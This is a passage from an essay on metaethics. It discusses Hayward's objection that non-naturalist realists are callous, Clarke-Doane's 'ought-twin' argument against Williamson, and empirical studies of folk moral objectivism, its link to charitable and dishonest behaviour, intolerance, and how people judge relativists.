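Hayward anticipated something like this. David Lewis had suggested that if there were no non-natural facts, people might accept another account of morality as second best, and Hayward suspects that many non-naturalists would. But Hayward says he is criticizing what the theory implies, not what its believers would do. A utilitarian can't defend his theory's demand that he push a man off a bridge to save others by saying that he would give up utilitarianism if he faced that choice.

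The comparison isn't quite fair. Utilitarianism, if true, requires the push when it would do the most good, but non-naturalism, if true, never requires anyone to neglect a partner or a dog. It has callous consequences only when combined with the discovery that there are no non-natural facts, which would itself be a reason to doubt the theory.

Hayward has a better point when he asks why anyone who thinks another theory could support her commitments should bother with non-natural facts. Blanchard, replying to Erdur, offers an answer by comparing the realist to a religious believer, who could stop claiming that only God gives life meaning and still believe in God. Similarly, a realist can agree that it would be objectionable to abandon her moral commitments if realism proved false, deny that realism requires this of her, and defend realism on other grounds, such as an analogy with mathematics.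 This position is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that only realism can explain why anything matters. Parfit would not have given up that claim, so Hayward's objection is stronger against him than against realists in general.

Matthew Bedke, who argues that non-naturalists must be either immoral or irrational, thinks Enoch's reply doesn't cover every case. The reply works for the dog because the neighbour is so sure about the dog. But she may be less sure that shrimps' pain matters than that non-naturalism is true. It might then be irrational for her to give up the theory rather than her view about shrimps. This is a fair objection to a realist who considers the shrimps on their own. But if she has already given up the theory because of the dog, the theory no longer threatens her view about shrimps.

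Golub (2021), in *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?*, also doubts that any version of the accusation will succeed. Realists who treat "it is objectively wrong" as just another moral claim have no separate metaphysics for their commitments to depend on. He thinks more ambitious realists may also escape the accusation if they form their metaphysical beliefs about morality carefully.

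What people care about also doesn't always follow from what they believe. Few people comfort a partner because they have deduced that the partner matters. Hayward accepts that somebody who stopped believing that anything matters might go on behaving decently, but he thinks she would have lost at least one of her motives, and that her partner could rightly resent the loss. This may be true of some people, but Bertrand Russell went on campaigning for decades after he stopped believing in Moore's non-natural goodness.

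### Whether anti-realists have the same fault

Error theorists usually agree with Parfit that if there are no objective moral facts, nothing matters morally, and they add that there are none. If believing this conditional is a fault, their fault is worse, because they also conclude that nothing matters morally. Like Russell, they may care as much as anyone, but they can't use Enoch's reply, because they have already made the inference he says realists would refuse to make.

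Subjectivists make the partner's importance depend on somebody's attitudes. Attitudes seem less remote than a non-natural realm, but they can change. If a man tells his partner that she matters because he would value her after full reflection, she has reason to worry that he might not. He could borrow Enoch's reply and say that if he learned his better-informed self would not care about her, he would reject subjectivism rather than stop believing that she matters.

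Expressivists fare best against Hayward's objection. They treat the question of what would make the dog's suffering stop mattering as an ordinary moral one, and they can answer that nothing would, unless it stopped hurting. Hayward is quite sympathetic to their view. He suspects that his objection applies not only to non-naturalism but to any theory that sets demanding conditions for moral truth, such as being universal or compelling to every rational being. It might then apply to Korsgaard's constructivism too, if she thinks the dog's claim on us depends on the success of her argument about valuing.

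None of this is evidence for or against non-natural facts, as Hayward himself says. He claims only that we shouldn't care whether they exist.

### Whether knowing what we ought to do is enough

In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that even if realism is true and we know all the moral facts, we might not know what to do. He is discussing a 2025 book by Timothy Williamson, who holds that moral and other evaluative claims often express truths independent of our minds, and that we know many of these truths. Clarke-Doane agrees, and thinks this kind of realism is "cheap". Williamson allows that there are a great many properties in the world, so it isn't surprising that words like "good" and "ought" pick out some of them.

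But other words could pick out other properties. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. Another property, which Clarke-Doane calls ought-twin, is just as real but sorts acts differently, so that we ought-twin not to kill the one. Somebody who knew all the facts about both properties would still have to decide which to follow. Telling them that they ought to do what they ought to do wouldn't settle the question, because it is equally true that they ought-twin to do what they ought-twin to do. Finding out which property the English word "ought" refers to wouldn't settle it either, because nobody should decide whether to kill someone based on what a word means.

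The man with the stick could use this argument. Without being ignorant of any moral fact, he might admit that he ought to put the stick down, but say that he follows ought-twin, which takes no account of dogs.

Clarke-Doane considers four replies on Williamson's behalf:

- People can know what they ought to do without being moved to do it. He agrees that this may be so, but his question is about what settles their deliberation, not what motivates them.
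- "Ought" may pick out a more natural property, one that marks a deeper division in the world. He borrows an answer from the philosopher Matti Eklund. If one community's word for "tasty" happened to track a chemical element, that wouldn't give it better taste in food. And if "natural" is itself a term of approval, there will be a "natural-twin" too.
- Perhaps there is no such property as ought-twin. This would be awkward for Williamson, who thinks properties are plentiful, and people could still ask whether to be guided by the moral properties that do exist.
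- Perhaps to know what one ought to do just is to have settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks whether this "settling" is a further fact. If it is, there will be a twin of it. If it is a commitment or an intention, then something other than knowledge has closed the question.

The last reply is the most promising for a realist, and Clarke-Doane may dismiss it too quickly. Someone can keep asking a question after he has been given the answer. A person can accept that a conclusion follows from premises he believes and still ask whether to believe it. No further fact about logic will force him to believe it, but we don't conclude that logic is useless for deciding what to believe. A realist can say that someone who asks whether to do what he ought to do already has his answer and only needs to act on it.

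Still, Clarke-Doane has shown that people have to decide what to do whatever the moral facts are. He suspects that they may not even need to know those facts to decide. To decide to rescue a drowning child, I need to know that he is drowning and that I can reach him, and it seems odd to check whether rescuing him would also be good.

Subjectivists don't avoid this problem. If "I ought to stop" means that I would want to stop after full reflection, it reports a fact, and I can still ask whether to do what my more reflective self would want. Clarke-Doane thinks that only non-cognitivists, such as expressivists, avoid the problem, provided they treat the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do. They settle that question by forming an intention, and since nobody can both stop and not stop, no twin is left to choose. But the man with the stick also settles it this way when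 he decides to carry on.

### What each neighbour may say about the other

A subjectivist could fairly call a realist callous if she sincerely said she would let someone keep beating a dog once a metaphysician had proved to her that there were no objective moral facts. If she says she would change her theory instead, he has no complaint about her character, though he may ask what the theory adds to her concern for the dog.

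She can say that his theory is false, and that it gives the wrong explanation of why cruelty would be bad on a street where everyone enjoyed it. But he climbed the fence when she did, so she has no grounds to say he cares less about the dog. If he had instead used his theory as an excuse, and told her that the beating was wrong only for people who minded it and so was none of his business, she could fairly blame him for leaving the dog to suffer. He could likewise blame her if she had stayed at home waiting for proof that the dog's pain was objectively bad.

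## Experiments on how realists and relativists behave and are judged (2008–2025)

The realist and the subjectivist who climbed the fence together are invented, and only evidence about real people can show whether those who believe in objective moral facts behave better than others, as the conduct claim predicts, or treat their opponents worse. Before psychologists could collect that evidence, they had to find out who believes in such facts, and they still disagree about how to do that.

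### How to ask people whether morality is objective

Most studies rely on a question about disagreement. In Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley's 2008 version, participants said how strongly they agreed with a moral statement, for example that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. They then learned that another participant sharply disagreed with them. They could conclude that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, that they themselves might be mistaken and the other person correct, or something else (Pölzler and Wright, 2019, *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*). Goodwin and Darley took "surely mistaken" as a sign of belief in objective moral truth. Psychologists usually call people who give such answers objectivists.

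The answers depended heavily on the issue. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) report in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that 83% of Goodwin and Darley's participants gave an objectivist answer about robbery and only 17% about euthanasia. Jennifer Wright and colleagues later repeated the study and let participants decide which statements were about morality. The share of objectivist answers still ranged from 5% for some moral statements to 85% for others. So most people seem to treat some moral questions as having a single correct answer and others as matters of opinion.

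A philosopher could hold this combination of views, but many participants may not have meant anything so definite. A realist who thinks there is a moral fact about euthanasia, but knows she could be wrong about it, should answer that she might be mistaken. Goodwin and Darley counted that answer as subjectivist, so their question partly measured confidence. In 2012 they also found that people gave more objectivist answers about an issue when the experimenters led them to think that most others agreed about it. Agreement can be evidence that there is a fact, as when witnesses to a crime agree, but people can also share tastes.

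Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright thought earlier researchers had offered participants too few answers. If two people from the same culture disagree about abortion, a realist will say that only one of them is right, but so will a relativist who thinks their culture's dominant view settles the matter. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), Pölzler and Wright therefore gave participants separate answers for realism, divine commands, cultural relativism, individual subjectivism, error theory and expressivism. Participants had to say, for example, whether morality is most like science, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition or exclamations such as "Yeah!" They also judged disagreements about particular statements, such as "Martin Luther King was a righteous man". The survey, which took 45 minutes on average, explained what metaethics is and tested whether participants had understood.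 Pölzler and Wright excluded 55 of the 172 participants, some for rushing and some for copying their explanations from Wikipedia.

Among the remaining 117 participants, 77% of answers to the general questions and 89% of answers about particular statements were anti-realist. These figures are based on counting the view that God's commands determine morality as realist. In their review, Pölzler and Wright counted it as anti-realist, which raised the figures to 87% and 92%. Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist, and none was consistently realist. Cultural relativism and individual subjectivism were the most popular views, and many people combined them. For example, one participant thought morality depends on "a person's personal opinion and the culture they grew up in".

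Much of the difference from earlier studies comes from how researchers classify the answers. Earlier researchers had counted anyone as a realist who said that only one of two people from the same culture was right. When Pölzler and Wright did the same, the share of realist answers about particular statements rose from 11% to 40%.

Their own figures may exaggerate how common anti-realism is. Most of their questions offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones, so anyone who guessed was more likely to pick an anti-realist answer. None of the statements was about murder or rape. Only 2% of the answers about refusing to hire someone because of their race were realist, and it is hard to believe that so few people think such a refusal is wrong regardless of anyone's standards. Participants were judging the statement that it is *not* wrong, which may have confused some of them.

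Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, got nearly the opposite result for acts that are plainly unjust. They were responding to a 2011 experiment by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, which asked participants to consider a man who tests his new knife by stabbing a passer-by. An American student thinks this is wrong, and another judge thinks it is permissible. Participants rated, from one to seven, their agreement that at least one of the two must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when the other judge was also American, 4.4 when he belonged to a warrior tribe in the Amazon and 3.2 when he was an alien who cared only about making pentagons. Sarkissian concluded that people become relativists when they think about radically different ways of life.

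Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same decline. But they also found that participants were less inclined to think that the tribesman knew the victim did not want to be stabbed than that the American knew, and even less inclined to think that the alien knew. Someone who supposes that the tribesman has a consensual ritual in mind can say that both judges are right, because they are judging different acts. When the researchers made it explicit that the victim was innocent and unwilling, 82% said that only the student who condemned the act was correct if the other judge was American, 74% if he came from the tribe and 53% if he was an alien.

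Even these answers do not show that the participants were realists. Simon Blackburn would also say that only the student was correct, because on his view saying so is another way of condemning the stabbing. Participants may have been condemning it too, without thinking about what makes it wrong. So nobody knows how many ordinary people are realists, and studies that compare "objectivists" with "relativists" mostly compare people who chose or read different sentences.

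### Donations and cheating

To test how believing in moral realism affects conduct, researchers have tried to bring the idea of objective morality briefly to mind, since they can't make anyone a realist for life. In *Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012), Durwin stood near subway stations in greater Boston and asked passersby to donate to a charity that helps poor children. Before describing the charity, he asked some people whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever you're from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. He asked a third group neither question.

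Of the 138 people who stopped, 46 heard the realist question, 45 heard the anti-realist one and 47 heard neither. Those who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups, which donated at about the same rate. At most, the experiment shows that a reminder of objective morality makes people better. It doesn't support the fear, which goes back to Locke's remarks about atheists, that denying the foundation of morality makes people worse.

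The experiment may not show even that, because all but one person agreed with whichever question Durwin asked. The groups therefore probably differed less in what they believed than in what they had just been thinking about. The realist question may just have firmly reminded people that some things are right. The question was also about moral rules that apply everywhere, which a subjectivist can accept. Sousa and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks it wrong for any radio station to play Britney Spears but admits that this is only his own taste.

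Durwin also knew what he hoped to find and assigned the questions in sequence rather than at random, so he could have unintentionally been more persuasive with some people. Young and Durwin partly address this concern by reporting the same basic pattern with canvassers who did not know the hypothesis.

They also ran an online version, in which people said how much of a possible $20 they would give to a charity of their choice, though no money changed hands. The 191 people whose answers they analysed offered an average of $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an anti-realist one and $6.17 after a question about the value of online studies. More of those who read the realist question offered the whole $20, but they were no more likely to offer something. About 80% of them did, compared with 90% in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

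Rai and Holyoak, in *Exposure to Moral Relativism Compromises Moral Behavior* (2013), gave some people a relativist case for putting up with female genital mutilation and others an absolutist case against it. Those given the relativist text cheated more in a raffle for a real reward than those given the absolutist one, and more than a control group. In a second experiment, participants who read an absolutist definition of morality said they were less willing to commit petty theft than those who read a relativist definition or were in the control group.

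So the relativist text apparently made people worse in the raffle experiment, while the absolutist text apparently made them better in the second. These results are compatible, but the case against relativism would be stronger if relativist texts had made people worse than the control group both times. The raffle experiment also mixes metaethics with a first-order message. Reading a plea to tolerate a harm as serious as genital mutilation might by itself weaken people's scruples for a while. A better test would use a text in which a relativist condemns the practice by her own standards and wants to stop it.

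Psychologists have good reason to want such results repeated, since one large project replicated only 36.1% of the findings it tested. Pölzler and Wright's review lists several findings about lay metaethics that later studies have supported, but the donation and cheating results are not among them. As far as the review shows, both results still depend on the original researchers' experiments.

Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024), in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, adapted some of Rai and Holyoak's questions for 150 people in China. Participants read one of three texts about marriage customs. The first presented monogamy as the only ethical form of marriage, the second presented all marriage customs as products of culture, and the third presented them as tools that societies develop to deal with particular problems, a view the researchers call moral pragmatism. They report that the third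 text made people more tolerant without making them behave worse. But with only about fifty people in each group, they could easily have missed a small increase in bad behaviour.

### How people treat those who disagree

Objectivists seem to be less tolerant of people who disagree with them. Goodwin and Darley (2012) found that the more objective people thought an issue was, the less comfortable they were with someone who disagreed, even after controlling for how strongly they held their opinions. Wright and colleagues found that objectivists also behaved less tolerantly, and Pölzler and Wright's review lists this connection among the most reliable results in the field. Relativism and tolerance often occur together, though relativism does not logically require tolerance.

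Objectivism and intolerance could go together because people who think an issue has a single truth see no reason to put up with error. But intolerance could also come first. Pölzler and Wright's review describes experiments in which making people disgusted or keener to punish someone led them to give more objectivist answers. People who argued to win also gave more objectivist answers than people who argued to learn. Moss and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which changing people's tolerance towards other groups changed how objective they thought morality was. Perhaps people often call something objectively wrong because they have already decided not to tolerate it. Wright thinks that each attitude encourages the other. The evidence that intolerance comes first is far from secure, since Pölzler and Wright call the replicability of several such experiments, including those on disgust, "less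 clear".

The connection is also weaker in politics than one might expect. For *The dual nature of partisan prejudice*, Viciana, Hannikainen and Gaitán Torres (2019) surveyed a representative sample of 1,051 Spanish adults. Participants gave their opinions on sixteen divisive statements, such as "abortion is immoral", and said whether two people who disagreed about each could both be right. They also guessed what supporters of their least favourite party would say. To measure prejudice, the researchers asked participants how much they would like a supporter of their favourite party, and one of their least favourite, as a neighbour, a boss, their children's teacher or a close relative's spouse.

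Objectivists were more prejudiced, but only slightly. The researchers compared how much prejudice rose, in standard deviations, with a rise of one standard deviation in each of three things:

| What rose | Rise in prejudice |
|---|---|
| Identification with one's own party over the least-liked one | 0.31 |
| Perceived moral disagreement with the other party's supporters | 0.28 |
| Objectivism | 0.10 |

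Viciana and colleagues also predicted that moral disagreement would matter more to objectivists than to relativists, since only objectivists think that an opponent must be mistaken. They found no sign of this. If objectivists disliked their opponents for getting the facts wrong, their dislike should grow faster than relativists' as the disagreement widened. So something else may explain the connection between objectivism and prejudice, such as a strict temperament that leads to both. A survey taken at a single time can't establish whether one causes the other or something else causes both.

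Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce intolerance by changing how they presented a moral issue. In one study of 200 people, half read a statement that monogamy is the only acceptable form of marriage, and half read about a country that legalised polygamy after losing many of its men in a war. The researchers then asked how willing participants would be to accept someone who disagreed with them, for example as a colleague or a nanny. On a scale of one to seven, people who agreed with the statement about monogamy averaged 2.43, while those who accepted the polygamy law averaged 3.72.

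But only 35 people accepted the law. The 65 who rejected it averaged 2.34, so the average for everyone who read about the war was about 2.8, not far above the figure for monogamy. The 35 may have been more easy-going to begin with. Neither text said whether morality is objective, and a realist could think that polygamy is objectively acceptable after a terrible war and objectively wrong at other times.

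### What people think of relativists

Moss and colleagues asked how people judge objectivists and relativists. They suspected that people take a metaethical remark mainly as a sign of whether the speaker will tolerate disagreement. In their first study, 210 Americans read how a man called John answered when asked whether two people who disagree about a moral issue can both be correct. In the version shown to 108 of them, John said that each can be correct according to their own moral standards, while in the version shown to the other 102, he said that there can be at most one correct answer.

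Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant and empathic, with a better moral character. They also thought he would make a better colleague, neighbour, roommate, friend or romantic partner. Their ratings of how seriously each John took morality did not clearly differ. In a second study, 200 people each rated a relativist and an objectivist side by side. They gave the relativist the same advantages, but this time they rated the objectivist as more serious about morality and more likely to consider them bad people if they disagreed with him.

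Nobody in these studies named a moral issue, so participants had to imagine one. Saying "each can be correct" sounds broad-minded if the issue is euthanasia but appalling if it is genocide. In a follow-up, the people under evaluation said explicitly that their view applied to all moral issues, but 42% of participants still thought that at least one of them meant only some issues. The results stayed the same when Moss and colleagues excluded these participants, but people do not always interpret such remarks as philosophers would.

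The third study used 44 specific issues. Each of 440 participants rated sixteen fictional people, which gave 7,040 ratings for nearly every trait. Some of these people agreed with the participant about the issue and some disagreed, and both groups included objectivists and relativists about it. The table shows who received the higher rating.

| Trait | When they agreed with the participant | When they disagreed |
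|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Relativists | Relativists |
| Empathy | Relativists | Relativists, by a wider margin |
| Moral seriousness | Objectivists, by a wider margin | Objectivists |
| Likely to condemn people who disagree | Objectivists | Objectivists |
| Good moral character | Objectivists | Relativists |
| Good social partner | No clear difference | Relativists |

The result for moral character makes sense if people want their allies to be committed and their opponents to be easy-going. When participants disagreed with the person they were rating, even objectivists about the issue rated relativists' character higher, so people do not merely favour those who share their metaethics. But when participants agreed with the person, objectivists preferred objectivists and relativists slightly preferred relativists.

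Allies gained most from objectivism when the issues were father-daughter incest, racial discrimination and shooting into a crowd. Moss and colleagues caution against relying heavily on this pattern because they noticed it only afterwards. If the pattern is real, the subjectivist neighbour might lose some respect among his allies by saying that the man with the stick could also be correct by his own standards. Any loss would come from that remark, which many subjectivists wouldn't make. An appraiser relativist, for example, can tell her allies that the man is simply wrong, and she may sound just like an objectivist.

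People seem to know which answer will please their audience. In the fourth study, Moss and colleagues asked 352 people to answer in a way that would impress someone who agreed with them about a moral issue and someone who disagreed, in varying order. Participants chose relativism more often for the opponent than for the ally. When asked whether appearing tolerant or appearing committed mattered more for making a good impression, 67% chose appearing tolerant for an opponent, compared with 21% for an ally.

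But in the last study, with 1,094 people, relativism was about equally common whether participants expected to be evaluated by someone who agreed with them, by someone who disagreed, or, in the control group, not at all. Moss and colleagues suspect that participants did not care what an anonymous stranger online would think of them, which is plausible. They also admit that if reputation does not normally influence people's answers, their broader explanation of why people take metaethical positions is in doubt. So far they have shown that such positions affect people's reputations, but not that people hold them for that reason.

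The participants were also an unusual group, since all were Americans who take surveys online. The first three studies recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Moss and colleagues cite a finding that about 40% of its workers are atheists or agnostics, compared with 10% of Americans. People in a devout community might judge relativists much more harshly. The researchers also did not test how people judge error theorists, expressivists or constructivists.

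High ratings also don't establish social standing. Participants liked the idea of having the relativist as a neighbour, but nobody asked them whether they would lend him money without a witness or feel bound to answer his objections. They were guessing at his character from a single sentence. Their guesses don't show that relativists actually have better characters, and Rai and Holyoak's raffle suggests the opposite.

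### Whether popular belief is evidence for realism

Many realists argue that morality seems to most people to be independent of what anyone thinks, and that we should take things to be as they seem until we have reason to doubt it. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, notes that this argument could never prove realism, because things may not be as they seem. He also denies that the early surveys showed that morality seems this way to most people. Goodwin and Darley, for instance, had asked whether a moral statement was true, false or an opinion, and counted both "true" and "false" as realist answers, though subjectivists and error theorists can give those answers too. Even with this scoring, which favoured realism, 62% of the answers were "opinion".

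Pölzler and Wright go further and suggest that ordinary opinion may favour anti-realism. That depends heavily on their own survey, and the answers about stabbing suggest that people sound much more realist when the act is bad enough. The American philosopher David Brink, a realist, had anticipated such evidence. He said that his appeal to common sense described what people's moral practice presupposes, not how they would answer a Gallup poll. Someone might choose relativism in a survey and then argue with the man with the stick as if he were missing a truth. Pölzler and Wright answer that realists have produced little evidence about such presuppositions, and that people may have no definite view until someone explains the question. Expressivists also have their own explanation of why people argue this way, so the practice alone would not settle the matter.

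People's answers seem to change with how many others they think agree with them, and perhaps with how disgusted they feel. Neither should affect whether moral facts depend on anyone's attitudes, so these answers are poor evidence for or against realism. The experiments on conduct and reputation are even weaker evidence, since a false belief can still improve people's conduct or reputation.
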